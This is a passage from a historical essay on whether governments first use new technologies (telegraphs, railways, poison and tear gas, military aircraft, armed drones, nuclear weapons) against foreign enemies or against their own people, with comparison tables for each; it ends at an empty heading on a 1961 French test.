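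In India, the British used the telegraph for imperial policing. On 11 May 1857 Indian soldiers who had mutinied at Meerut reached Delhi, and telegraph clerks there sent a warning north before the rebels took the city. The news reached British officers in Lahore, who disarmed several Indian regiments on 13 May, before they had decided whether to join the revolt. Rebels later pulled down hundreds of miles of telegraph wire. The warning helped the British hold the Punjab, but retaking Delhi and the Ganges valley took more than a year of fighting, much of it by Indian troops who had stayed loyal. British officials exaggerated when they said afterwards that the telegraph had saved India.

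### Reformers, strikers and open access

Some opponents of governments also benefited from the new networks. The Peel Web concludes that the railway hindered the Chartists but helped the Anti-Corn-Law League, which campaigned against duties on imported grain. The League's wealthy supporters could pay for its speakers to travel, and it was never likely to face troops. It won in 1846, when Parliament voted to repeal the duties.

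Railway workers had more power than passengers because they could stop the trains. In July 1877 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages for the second time in a year, and workers at Martinsburg, West Virginia, refused to let freight trains leave. When militiamen tried to protect a train, its crew walked away and no one would replace them. News of the strike spread by telegraph, and within days workers had stopped trains in many other cities.

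In Pittsburgh many local militiamen sympathised with the strikers, so the authorities brought in about 600 militiamen by rail from Philadelphia, some 500 kilometres away. On 21 July they fired on a crowd and killed about twenty people. The crowd then besieged them in a railway building and set fire to the yards. President Rutherford Hayes sent federal troops to several states, largely by train, and the strike collapsed within a few weeks. The railway had spread the strike and made it costly, but it also let the authorities replace local soldiers who might not fire on their neighbours with outsiders willing to shoot.

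The French experience suggests that opening the telegraph to commercial users need not weaken state control. A law of 1850 opened the state's electric telegraph to the public on terms that Mayer describes. Senders had to prove their identity and write in plain language, and clerks kept a signed copy of most messages. A director could refuse any message in the interest of public order or morals, and the government could suspend private messages on any line. The service gave merchants faster communication while giving officials a record of who had written to whom. Digital surveillance later drew in a similar way on networks that people had joined for their own convenience.

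Private ownership limited the state more than public access did. In 1868 the British government planned to buy out the telegraph companies. Grimston warned in *The Government and the Telegraphs* that a government department would then monitor messages, as happened abroad. He chaired the largest company and had a business to defend, but the French law shows that his fear was reasonable. According to BT Archives' *Private telegraph companies*, the Post Office took over the system in 1870. Yet even private ownership had not obstructed the state in April 1848, because the law Parliament passed to create the main company included a power of seizure.

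Open access therefore weakened governments' everyday control more than their control in a crisis. They lost their monopoly on fast news, and closing a network that businesses relied on became expensive. But they could still put their own traffic first, and protesters had no comparable way to command a train or clear a line. Workers' refusal to run the trains was the most effective check, but it failed once the government found enough people to replace or guard them.

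### The five facts for each network

For railways and electric telegraphs, the first use was civilian.

| | Optical telegraph | Railway | Electric telegraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First use** | Summer 1794, for news of the war with the coalition | 1830, for the first line between two large cities | Late 1830s, on British railways |
| **First internal use** | November 1799, in the coup of Brumaire (factional); against unrest by 1817 | August 1842 at the latest, against strikers in northern England | April 1848 at the latest, against the Chartists; imperial policing in India in 1857 |
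| **Gap** | About 5 years | About 12 years; the first large troop movement in a war between states came 17 years later still | About 10 years |
| **Control** | The French state, under the interior ministry from 1799 | Private companies in Britain and the United States, with troops carried at the state's request | Private companies in Britain until 1870, subject to seizure; the state in France |
| **People needed** | About 1,000 operators by 1833, but only a few directors who knew the code | A small crew for each train, with many signalmen and track workers | One clerk at each end, and crews to repair the wire |

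## Poison gas and tear gas

Chemical weapons range from irritants to poisons meant to kill. Irritants such as tear gas make the eyes, nose and throat burn, and the effects usually fade soon after a person reaches clean air. Chlorine and phosgene damage the lungs, mustard gas burns the skin and airways, and nerve agents such as sarin can stop a person's breathing within minutes. The boundary between the two depends partly on the dose, since tear gas can kill in a closed room.

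French police used tear gas before any modern army did. Governments first used lethal gas in foreign war and only later against people under their own rule.

### Tear gas in Paris and at the front

Popular accounts say that the Paris police had tear-gas grenades by about 1912 and that French soldiers took them to war in 1914. This is roughly right, but some versions get the target wrong. Trefz, in *The First Chemical Weapon Used in World War I*, suggests that the first use was probably during riots in Paris around 1912. According to the much more detailed chronology from The Trench, the first target was a lone man in March 1913, and the police chief, Louis Lépine, was not thinking of crowds.

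Lépine wanted a way to deal with the Bonnot Gang, anarchist bank robbers who were better armed than his officers. In April 1912 more than 500 people surrounded a house at Choisy-le-Roi where Jules Bonnot was hiding, and the police blew it up with dynamite. The next day, Lépine asked the city's laboratory for a chemical that would subdue barricaded criminals gently. His chemists proposed ethyl bromoacetate, which had little effect in the open air but was unbearable indoors. The police adopted a flare pistol that fired canisters holding 10 to 12 cubic centimetres of the chemical.

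It is less certain how the weapon reached the front. The Trench cites a story from SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare, that a conscripted policeman brought some grenades back from leave. *Chemical weapons in World War I* (2018) puts the army's cartridges at about 19 cubic centimetres, so soldiers may also have had a different model. The Germans did not notice the gas, but the French army used up its stock and ordered more by November.

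The Hague Declaration of 1899 influenced the choice of chemical by banning projectiles whose purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The French army's secret commission of 1905 therefore had orders to find a gas that was neither, and it rejected most of the 30 or so substances it tested as too aggressive. Some earlier officers had thought mild chemicals were useless. Military Review's *A testing ground for new types of weapons* describes a nineteenth-century Russian trial in which a gas shell exploded near a dozen cats. All of them survived, with watering eyes, and the general in charge advised the tsar to rule out chemical shells.

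### Chlorine at Ypres

The German army also began with irritants. According to Brooke (2013), it fired 18,000 shells of xylyl bromide, a tear gas, at Russian positions west of Warsaw in January 1915. The liquid barely evaporated in the cold, and the attack failed.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German engineers opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards French and Algerian troops. This was the first large use of lethal gas in war. Thousands of soldiers fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. Estimates of the dead range from under a thousand to 5,000. The Hague Declaration covered only projectiles, so its wording did not prohibit releasing gas from cylinders.

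Both sides soon had masks and gas. Gas still killed and injured many soldiers, but it no longer opened gaps in the line like the one at Ypres, so it was decisive mainly against people who had no masks and could not retaliate with gas.

### Tear gas for American police

In the United States, tear gas passed from the army to the police. American troops had used it experimentally in France, and after the war the army's Chemical Warfare Service needed a peacetime purpose. The Trench describes how the Service promoted research into irritants and kept in touch with veterans who had taken jobs in the chemical industry. One of the Service's arguments was that tear gas was a humane way to break strikes, because police would otherwise shoot the strikers.

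American police forces were ready customers for tear gas, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. At a demonstration of the gas in Philadelphia in July 1921, about 200 policemen tried to rush a few men armed with it and retreated weeping. A Senate committee later found that employers and public authorities had bought about $1.25 million worth of gas between 1933 and 1937, mostly during or in expectation of strikes.

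This is one of the better-documented cases of a method returning from war, since the same agency, veterans and chemicals were involved in both military and police use. However, large strikes after 1918 gave American police a domestic reason to buy tear gas, as the Bonnot Gang had given the Paris police. The war probably does more to explain why the gas was cheap and well advertised than why the police wanted it.

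### Tambov, 1921

In August 1920 peasants in Tambov province, south-east of Moscow, rebelled against the Soviet government's forced collection of grain. On 12 June 1921 the Red Army commander there, Mikhail Tukhachevsky, signed Order No. 0116. *The use of chemical weapons in Russia* (meerov21, 2019) translates the order as instructing his troops to clear the forests with poison gas, and to calculate the cloud so that it would destroy everything hidden there.

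Russian historians have published artillery reports from Tambov that record 47 chemical shells fired on 13 July and another 59 in early August, at an island in a lake. The total is 106 shells, compared with the 18,000 that had failed west of Warsaw. Other firings may have left no record, but nobody has produced a reliable count of deaths from gas at Tambov. Window on Eurasia (2020), a blog, relays claims that the gas killed thousands, and that the Bolsheviks might have lost the countryside if they had not become the first government to use chemical weapons on its own people. There is much less evidence of actual use than these claims suggest.

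The shells probably contained chloropicrin, a strong irritant that can also kill by damaging the lungs. It would disperse quickly in the open, and gas is difficult to use in woodland because the air hardly moves. British officers fighting the Red Army in northern Russia two years earlier had also worried about using gas in forests. When Major-General Ironside was offered a secret chemical weapon, he asked whether it would work where trees shut out the wind (Jones 2019, *North Russia 1919*). Britain then dropped it from aircraft, an external use in the same civil war.

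Historians of the revolt give gas little importance in explaining its defeat. Landis (2022), in *Situating Peasant War, 1918–21*, notes that government forces in the province more than tripled in the first half of 1921, to over 100,000. Most of them garrisoned villages and towns, which cut the rebels off from food, fresh horses and information. The authorities also took hostages and carried out executions, and in February they had promised to end grain requisitioning in the province. DuGarm, in *Peasant Wars in Tambov Province*, likewise thinks the revolt was doomed once Moscow could concentrate its forces.

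The Bolsheviks therefore still needed large numbers of obedient soldiers, even with gas. Tambov still matters for the order of use, because the government clearly intended to kill its own subjects with gas and fired at least some. The Bolsheviks may have used gas there even earlier. The post by meerov21 quotes a delegate from Tambov who told a party council in December 1918 that Trotsky had sent armoured cars and canisters of gas against a revolt there. The delegate belonged to a rival party, and he did not say that anyone had opened the canisters.

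### People without masks

In the 1920s, Spain used phosgene, chloropicrin and mustard gas for imperial policing against Berber rebels in the Rif, the mountainous north of its Moroccan protectorate. Aircraft dropped some of the gas. The Riffians had no gas to use in return, and the mustard gas contaminated villages and fields as well as fighters.

Nazi Germany carried out the largest killings by gas, without using battlefield weapons. From 1940 Nazi officials murdered disabled patients, most of them German citizens, with carbon monoxide in sealed rooms. They went on to murder more than two million Jews in gas chambers, using engine exhaust, carbon monoxide and the cyanide pesticide Zyklon B. Germany also had nerve agents during the war but never used them in battle, probably partly because it feared Allied retaliation.

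The Iraqi government first used gas on a foreign enemy. Its forces fired mustard gas at Iranian troops in 1983 and a nerve agent the following year. In April 1987 they began gassing Kurdish villages in northern Iraq. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas and nerve agents on Halabja, a Kurdish town that Iranian soldiers and Kurdish fighters had just captured, and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people. Halabja counts as domestic use despite the presence of Iranian troops, because the town was full of Iraqi citizens. The attacks of 1987 and 1988 therefore fit the pattern in which soldiers learn to use a weapon abroad and then use it at home.

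The Syrian government stockpiled chemical weapons mainly to deter Israel, but never used them against it. The first reported uses were in Syria's civil war, in late 2012 and early 2013. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The United States government counted 1,429 dead, including 426 children, while other early counts were in the hundreds. Brooke reports that President Vladimir Putin called it "utter nonsense" to think the Syrian government would use chemical weapons while its army was advancing. United Nations inspectors soon confirmed that sarin had been used, and the rockets and the amount of sarin pointed to the government. Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, but international investigators later found that its forces had continued to use chlorine and sarin.

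Syria's poison gas counts as outward first if dated by its purchase, but inward first if dated by its use. The people of the Damascus suburbs, unlike Israel, could not retaliate.

### Gas as a substitute for a strong army

Saddam Hussein and the Assads both feared their own officers, and coup-proofing may help explain why such rulers want chemical weapons. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue that a coup-proofed army gives a ruler less fighting strength for his money, so when he faces an external threat he tries to compensate, which he can do by forming alliances or pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For instance, if coup-proofing halved the value of an extra battalion but did not affect that of a gas shell, the shell's value relative to the battalion would double.

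Brown and his co-authors tested both predictions statistically on countries around the world between 1970 and 2001. They found that rulers who had done more coup-proofing were more likely to pursue such weapons and to form alliances. This correlation may not be causal, because a regime that fears its officers may also have more enemies or fewer scruples. Secret weapons programmes are also hard to date.

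The study measures whether rulers pursued these weapons, so it cannot show whom they used the weapons on. Its explanation combines the inward and outward hypotheses, because a ruler's fear of his own army leads him to buy a weapon for use against foreigners. Gas may also suit him because a stock of nerve agent, like a submarine, is of little use in a coup. But once he has the gas, he can also use it on a rebellious province.

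### Banned in war, allowed at home

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". It did not prohibit states from making or storing them, or from using them in policing. Many governments thought the phrase "other gases" included tear gas, but the United States disagreed. American makers and supporters of tear gas helped block ratification, and the country did not join until 1975, after its forces had used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam.

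The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its members to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so a member government that uses sarin on its own citizens violates it even in peacetime. Article I(5) bans riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", but police may use them on crowds because Article II(9)(d) permits chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". To qualify as a riot-control agent, a chemical must have effects that disappear shortly after exposure ends.

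Supporters of allowing tear gas for police but not in war usually point to escalation. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is lethal and may reply with something worse, whereas protesters have no chemical weapons. Armies have also used irritants to drive people out of shelter and then shoot them. Supporters argue that tear gas often gives police an alternative to bullets. Also, several governments would not have accepted a treaty that took tear gas away from their police.

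Tear gas reduces harm if it replaces gunfire, but adds to harm if officers use it on a crowd they would otherwise have left alone. It is more dangerous in confined spaces, which is where Lépine meant to use it. In August 2013, 37 prisoners died near Cairo after Egyptian police fired tear gas into a packed van. A complete ban on police use might prevent such deaths, but it could lead some forces to rely more on batons and guns.

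Critics also object that the Convention does not define "law enforcement". In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. In 2021 the Convention's members decided that spraying such chemicals, which act on the central nervous system, is not consistent with law enforcement.

Whether using tear gas is legal depends on the setting. In late 2024 and in 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Convention, reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. Ukraine says that Russian troops used the gas, which Russia denies. Using CS at the front would be illegal, although it would be legal to use it against a riot in Moscow.

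In the United States, federal immigration agents used tear gas on protesters in Chicago in 2025 and in Minneapolis in January 2026. A judge restricted its use in Chicago in November 2025, but an appeals court suspended her order within two weeks. The judge relied on the U.S. Constitution because the Convention does not specify how much tear gas police may use or on whom.

In December 2025 the BBC reported evidence that Georgian police had added camite, a First World War irritant, to the water cannon they used on protesters in Tbilisi a year earlier. Some protesters described symptoms that lasted for weeks, which would be hard to reconcile with the Convention's definition of a riot-control agent. The Georgian government denied the report.

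### The five facts for each kind of gas

| | Irritants | Lethal agents |
|---|---|---|
| **First use** | March 1913, by the Paris police | 22 April 1915, by German troops at Ypres |
| **First internal use** | March 1913, on one barricaded man | Summer 1921 at Tambov, if the shells there count as lethal; otherwise 1940 at the latest, on disabled patients in Germany |
| **Gap** | Zero; external use followed after 17 months | About 6 years, or about 25 without Tambov; about 4 years within Iraq |
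| **Control** | Police forces and armies; American companies also sold to employers | Armies and air forces under central command; Nazi officials and the SS for the gas chambers |
| **People needed** | One officer with a grenade | A small gun crew or aircrew, with chemists and factory workers behind them; over a thousand men for a cylinder attack |

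## Military aircraft and armed drones

Aircraft let an army watch and attack people far beyond the reach of its soldiers. Armed drones, which a crew flies from the ground, also removed the risk to the pilot. Militaries first used both in wars abroad. Rebels were bombing their own country's navy about eighteen months after the first air raid, but the first drone strike by a government on its own territory seems to have come some fourteen years after the first American drone strike.

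### Libya and Mexico

Italy declared war on the Ottoman Empire in September 1911 to take what is now Libya. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane*, Italy shipped all nine of its army's aircraft to Tripoli, where they first flew reconnaissance. On 1 November, Second Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four small bombs on a camp at Ain Zara, near Tripoli. A press report reprinted by Airminded (2011), an aviation history blog, described about 2,000 Turks fleeing in all directions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Airpower Turns 100* says that most of the bombs exploded in open desert and others hit noncombatants.

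Italy was fighting another state, so this was external use. But on 5 November it proclaimed the territory Italian, so by its own claim its airmen were bombing rebels from then on. The next day, the Italian general staff announced that bombing had had a "wonderful moral effect upon the Arabs".

In Mexico, the first known aerial bombing was carried out for rebels fighting the government. General Victoriano Huerta had overthrown President Francisco Madero in February 1913, and Álvaro Obregón, a commander in the north-west, joined the revolt against him. IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, reports that Obregón approached the French aviator Didier Masson in Los Angeles that April. Obregón offered nearly $5,000 for Masson's aeroplane and hired him to attack government ships at the port of Guaymas. HistoryNet dates the rebels' search for aircraft to January, which is probably too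 early because Huerta had not yet seized power.

The RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1913* dates Masson's first bombs to 10 May, though he may have dropped them three days later. The Colonist's *The Mexican Insurrection* (1913), a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, credited him with driving the gunboats out to sea and repeated his own claim that he had killed 50 soldiers in their trenches. In April 1914 Gustavo Salinas, another of Obregón's pilots, bombed the warship *Guerrero* to save a rebel gunboat. MexConnect's *The World's first aerial bombing* adds that the *Guerrero* sank the same gunboat two months later. The article's title is wrong, because aerial bombing began more than two years before Salinas's attack.

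Madero's government bought three monoplanes in May 1912, and Huerta's men practised bombing a chalk circle outside the capital in April 1913. Either government may have used aircraft against rebels before Masson's flights, but there is no clear record of it.

### Somaliland, 1920

The main powers entered the First World War with several hundred flimsy aircraft between them and ended it with many thousands. The war also left Britain with a separate air service, the Royal Air Force (RAF), which the army and navy wanted to break up. The RAF's chief, Sir Hugh Trenchard, needed to find a peacetime role for it.

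In British Somaliland, Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, whom the British called the Mad Mullah, had fought them for twenty years. According to Roe's *Air Power in British Somaliland, 1920*, four earlier campaigns had cost just over £3 million, and more than 1,400 soldiers had died in them. The army wanted at least two divisions for a fifth. Trenchard sent 174 men, who had eight aircraft ready by January 1920.

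Six aircraft took off on the first raid, but only one found Hassan's headquarters. Its first bomb killed Hassan's uncle and singed Hassan's own clothes. After four days the RAF switched to supporting the ground forces, which included a camel corps, African and Indian infantry, and tribal riflemen. These forces took Hassan's last fortress in February, and he fled to Ethiopia. The operation cost about £83,000.

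That figure made the RAF's reputation, but airmen flew most of their sorties in support of troops. Hassan's force had also shrunk from about 6,000 fighters in 1913 to under 1,000, and they had moved into stone forts, which were easier to find and bomb than raiding parties. The commander of the air unit had one good piece of evidence that the bombing worked. At Baran, which his aircraft had not bombed, the defenders fought to the last man, whereas the garrisons of two stronger forts fled soon after air attacks. The bombing probably spared the British some difficult sieges, but soldiers still had to catch those who fled.

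### The cost of air control in Iraq

Britain had taken Iraq from the Ottomans in the First World War and faced a general revolt there in 1920. Corum's *Air Control*, a critical history of the policy, reports that suppressing the revolt cost £40 million and left more than 1,000 soldiers and an estimated 8,450 rebels dead or missing. Winston Churchill, the minister for war and air, had already asked Trenchard whether he would take responsibility for controlling Iraq. According to Omissi, a historian of the RAF's colonial role, Churchill imagined doing this with aircraft carrying gas bombs and as few as 14,000 troops. Historians have found no good evidence that the RAF dropped gas in Iraq, though Spanish aircraft did drop it in the Rif.

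The RAF took command in October 1922 with eight squadrons, under a policy called air control. Walters, an RAF officer who later defended it, compares a garrison costing £30 million a year with £3–4 million under the new system. The saving looks less simple in the figures that a minister gave in February 1929, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Iraq armed forces cost*:

| Financial year | Cost to Britain | RAF squadrons, 1 April | Infantry battalions, 1 April |
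|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | £20.7 million | 5 | 43 |
| 1922–23 | £7.2 million | 8 | 15 |
| 1923–24 | £5.7 million | 8 | 13 |
| 1925–26 | £4.0 million | 8 | 8 |
| 1927–28 | £2.1 million | 5 | 5 |

Twenty-eight of the 43 battalions had already left six months before the RAF took command. Many had come only to put down the revolt and would have left anyway. A defender of air control could reply that ministers were willing to withdraw so many only because they expected the RAF to take over. But 13 battalions remained in April 1923, so a few squadrons were not holding the country alone. The Iraqi government was meanwhile tripling its own spending on the forces. Corum adds that India paid for the Indian troops, which would hide part of the cost, but the minister said his figures included those troops.

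In *Drones*, a history of air control and its modern parallels, Satia (2014) argues that air control's low cost also mattered politically. British taxpayers were tired of the occupation, and a policy that cost them little could continue without much scrutiny.

### Warnings, bombs and the dead

Charles Portal, who commanded the RAF in Aden, described its method in 1937 as an "inverted blockade". A political officer flew to a landing ground near the offending tribe and gave its leader a final demand. If the tribe did not comply within ten days, its people had to leave their village with their animals, and leaflets repeated the warning. Aircraft then bombed the village, concentrating on the leader's house, until its people tired of living elsewhere and gave in. By Portal's account, the only people killed in one two-month blockade were three tribesmen who tried to dismantle an unexploded bomb.

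Practice was often harsher. Corum finds that field officers preferred to attack without warning because surprise was more effective, and that the RAF bombed Iraqi tribes that had not paid their taxes. The RAF's bombing was also inaccurate. Of 182 bombs it dropped on the North-West Frontier of India in November 1928, 102 missed the target villages. One officer there recalled that he could attack any gathering of ten people, and that he once treated a group of nine as close enough to ten.

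Nobody knows how many Iraqis the bombing killed. Satia writes that a hundred casualties in one operation were not unusual. Officials treated the effects of bombing as guesswork and dismissed local complaints because they believed Arabs exaggerated. Walters calls air control relatively humane, and fairly points out that army columns burned whole villages. But he relies heavily on documents by RAF officers, who had a service to defend and seldom saw the results from the ground. Their low estimates deserve little trust, although Satia cannot offer a total instead.

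The evidence on effectiveness is better. Bombing or the threat of it often stopped a cattle raid, but Corum finds that the raids usually resumed within a year or so. Bombing achieved less against organised rebels. In May 1924 the RAF dropped messages ordering the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud to surrender. When he did not reply, it assembled 42 aircraft and dropped 28 tons of bombs on his base, Sulaimaniya, in two days, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1924*. It took three years of combined air and ground fighting to drive him into exile.

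Air control was least suited to towns. Trenchard himself thought that bombs could not clear a crowd in a built-up area without hitting bystanders. When Arabs in Palestine revolted in 1936, the British cabinet vetoed a plan to bomb Nablus and sent thousands of troops instead. For the same reason, bombers were a poor weapon against strikers in Britain, whatever ministers thought of the ethics. Omissi notes that the RAF nevertheless intervened against organised workers at home and rebels in Ireland. During the General Strike of 1926, its aircraft carried the government's newspaper.

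### Tulsa and Blair Mountain, 1921

On 31 May and 1 June 1921, as many as 10,000 white residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, attacked the Black district of Greenwood, killed hundreds of people and destroyed 35 city blocks. The Department of Justice's *Review and Evaluation Tulsa Race Massacre* (2025) treats it as undisputed that aircraft crews followed the movements of Black residents and informed law enforcement. The aircraft probably belonged to two private companies, Curtiss-Southwest and Sinclair Oil, but the police had deputised hundreds of the attackers, so the surveillance was a form of internal coercion.

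It remains unclear whether the crews also dropped firebombs or shot at people. Many survivors reported seeing burning material fall. The lawyer B. C. Franklin described turpentine bombs in an account he wrote ten years later, and the journalist Mary Jones Parrish wrote soon after the attack that she had seen men with rifles boarding aircraft. Sceptics say that lighting anything in the open cockpit of a wood-and-cloth biplane would have endangered the crew. Some witnesses may have seen signal rockets. No pilot appears to have testified, and the Department of Justice reached no firm conclusion.

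Its investigators also found an earlier case in which the city hired three heavily armed pilots for one day in May 1919 to watch for radicals.

There is no serious doubt that aircraft dropped bombs at Blair Mountain in West Virginia. In late August 1921, about 10,000 armed miners marched to support the union in the southern coalfields. Don Chafin, the sheriff of Logan County, held the ridge against them with several thousand men, paid largely by the coal companies. Pilots in hired private aircraft dropped home-made bombs on the miners. The union's lawyers later produced one that had failed to explode. No death from the bombing has been confirmed. The army sent its own aircraft, including bombers, but used them only for reconnaissance. The miners, many of them veterans, mostly went home when federal soldiers arrived.

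### Franco's airlift, 1936

Aircraft had a far greater effect on a struggle for power in Spain, mainly by carrying soldiers. Army officers rose against the elected government in July 1936, but failed in Madrid, Barcelona and most other large cities. Their best troops, under General Francisco Franco, were in Spanish Morocco. They could not safely sail to the mainland, because sailors on most Spanish warships had overthrown their officers and sided with the government.

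Franco appealed to Hitler and Mussolini, who sent transport aircraft and bombers within days. From late July to October, German crews flew more than 13,000 soldiers to southern Spain, and Franco's army advanced on Madrid. The airlift helped turn a failing coup into a civil war that lasted almost three years. Franco might have found another way to get his men across, since some crossed by sea in August under air cover and the crews enforcing the blockade lacked trained officers and did it badly. But the delay could have been fatal to a revolt that was losing in most of the country.

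Franco's faction used a technology it did not own. A few foreign aircrews did the job he had expected a navy to do, and they had no Spanish relatives or loyalties to make them hesitate.

### Armed drones since 2001

The United States test-fired a missile from a Predator drone in February 2001 and used one in war on 7 October, the first night of its campaign in Afghanistan. The crew was hunting the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, and missed him. In November another drone took part in an attack near Kabul that killed Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Iran had reportedly armed drones with rockets during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, which would also have been external use.

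American strikes later spread to countries where the United States was not openly at war. Satia cites estimates that about 300 CIA strikes in Pakistan under President Barack Obama killed roughly 3,000 people, including several hundred civilians. In September 2011 a drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda propagandist and American citizen. If the test is who fired and at whom, this counts as a government using the weapon on a member of its own political community, though on foreign soil.

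In September 2015, Pakistan's army used its own drone against militants in North Waziristan, in what seems to have been the first clear drone strike by a government inside its own borders. The RAF had bombed the same region in the 1920s.

Ethiopia's government went to war in November 2020 with the party that ruled its northern region of Tigray and had dominated the national government until 2018. A year later, Tigrayan forces were within about 200 kilometres of the capital. The government had by then acquired armed drones from abroad, reportedly from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, and used them to attack the Tigrayans' long supply lines. The Tigrayans retreated in December 2021. Drones probably contributed a good deal to the retreat, as did mass recruitment and the Tigrayans' distance from their bases. On 7 January 2022 a strike hit a camp for displaced people at Dedebit. The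 United Nations human rights office counted at least 59 dead there, and at least 108 civilians killed by air strikes across Tigray in the first two weeks of that year.

In Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021, casualty counts rarely separate drones from other aircraft. In one of the worst attacks, in April 2023, the army used a jet and a helicopter against the village of Pazigyi and killed more than 160 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The army had owned Chinese military drones for years, but its opponents were quicker to make use of cheap commercial ones.

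Haiti's government has used the simplest weapons of the three. Gangs controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and outgunned the police. In March 2025 a task force under the prime minister began attacking the gangs with small drones carrying explosives, with help from Vectus Global, a private company founded by the American contractor Erik Prince. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths from the strikes by January 2026, at least 17 of them children. According to the Associated Press, one strike in September 2025 killed at least eight children in the Cité Soleil district. The gangs still held most of the city at the end of 2025.

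### Do cheap weapons with few operators come home sooner?

The dates alone suggest the opposite, since drones took about fourteen years to be used in an internal war and aeroplanes took a year and a half. But the Predator was expensive, and keeping one on patrol around the clock took well over a hundred people, including mechanics and analysts. It also belonged to a government with enemies abroad and no armed revolt at home.

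The delay before domestic use almost disappeared once threatened governments had their own drones. As far as is known, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Haiti all first used armed drones on people inside their own borders. Obregón could buy a plane for $5,000 in 1913, and a Haitian task force could buy drones from a shop. Low prices therefore seem to shorten the delay mainly by changing who can own the weapon.

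This does not prove that drones make rulers more willing to attack at home. Governments facing rebellions are the most likely to buy drones, and the Ethiopian and Burmese air forces were already using jets to bomb their compatriots. A better test would compare what governments did before and after they acquired drones, which requires data on adoption across many countries.

The argument about operators has more support. Obregón hired a French pilot, Chafin used hired pilots, Franco borrowed German airmen, and Haiti's government turned to a foreign contractor. A weapon that needs only a few skilled operators lets a government or faction hire outsiders instead of asking its own soldiers to fire on their neighbours. Hiring a whole army of outsiders would have been expensive and conspicuous.

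Cheap drones help rebels too. In October 2023 an alliance of armed groups in northern Myanmar began an offensive, dropping bombs from commercial drones on army outposts and overrunning scores of them. The army then bought large numbers of similar drones and jammers, and regained some of the ground. Syrian rebels used home-made drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2018 two drones exploded near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a military parade. His government called it an assassination attempt.

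Rebels with drones may treat civilians no better than governments do. In August 2024, drones and shells killed Rohingya families who were trying to flee from Myanmar to Bangladesh. Witnesses told Reuters that dozens had died. Survivors blamed the Arakan Army, a rebel group, which denied responsibility.

### The five facts for aircraft and drones

| | Military aircraft | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|
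| **First use** | October 1911, for Italian reconnaissance in Libya; first bombs on 1 November | October 2001, by the United States in Afghanistan, unless the reports about Iran in the 1980s are right |
| **First internal use** | May 1913, by Mexican rebels (factional); May 1919 at the latest for internal coercion, by surveillance in Tulsa; imperial policing by early 1920 at the latest | September 2015, by Pakistan; September 2011 if the killing of al-Awlaki counts |
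| **Gap** | About a year and a half | About 14 years, or 10 with al-Awlaki; zero within Pakistan, Ethiopia and Haiti |
| **Control** | Air forces, but also rebel generals, private companies and foreign allies | The CIA and armed forces at first; later a Haitian task force with contractors, and many rebel groups |
| **People needed** | One or two in the aircraft; 174 men for the eight aircraft in Somaliland, with ground troops to follow up | Over a hundred for a Predator on constant patrol; one or two for a small commercial drone |

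## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one bomb can destroy most of a city. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, counts eight more states that have built the bomb, and no state has used one in war since Nagasaki.

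Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that rulers first use new technologies within their own political communities. The only two nuclear attacks were on a foreign enemy, and no government or faction has ever used a nuclear weapon against its compatriots. The choice of target in 1945 shows little by itself, because the United States was at war with Japan and faced no revolt at home. Later internal conflicts are better evidence. Russia fought two wars in Chechnya, India has fought insurgents in Kashmir, and Pakistan has fought them along the Afghan border, all without using nuclear weapons.

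### Little use against rebels, some use in a struggle for power

The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about 12 square kilometres of the city. A ruler who used such a bomb on a rebellious town would destroy much of what he was fighting to keep. The wind could also carry radioactive dust to loyal districts. Protesters in the capital would be unlikely to believe a nuclear threat, since the ruler lives there too. He might be willing to destroy a remote camp, or a region whose people he wanted to get rid of, but artillery and aircraft can do that with less risk of foreign intervention.

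The closest thing to a documented proposal for internal use seems to have been partly a joke. In January 1960, when opponents of President Charles de Gaulle's Algerian policy revolted in Algiers, one of his ministers suggested attacking the insurgents with France's first nuclear device, which was about to be tested in the Sahara.

Possession of nuclear weapons can still matter in a struggle for power. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) presents case studies of political upheaval in four nuclear-armed states: France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. In a chapter on the lessons of these cases, the political scientist Peter Feaver argues that control of the weapons became a symbol of who governed. When President Boris Yeltsin of Russia had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief took his nuclear briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the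 power."

A faction with nuclear weapons may also deter foreign governments from helping its rivals, or bargain by threatening to keep the weapons. Coup-proofing may lead rulers to seek nuclear weapons, as it may with poison gas.

### The French test of 25 April 1961

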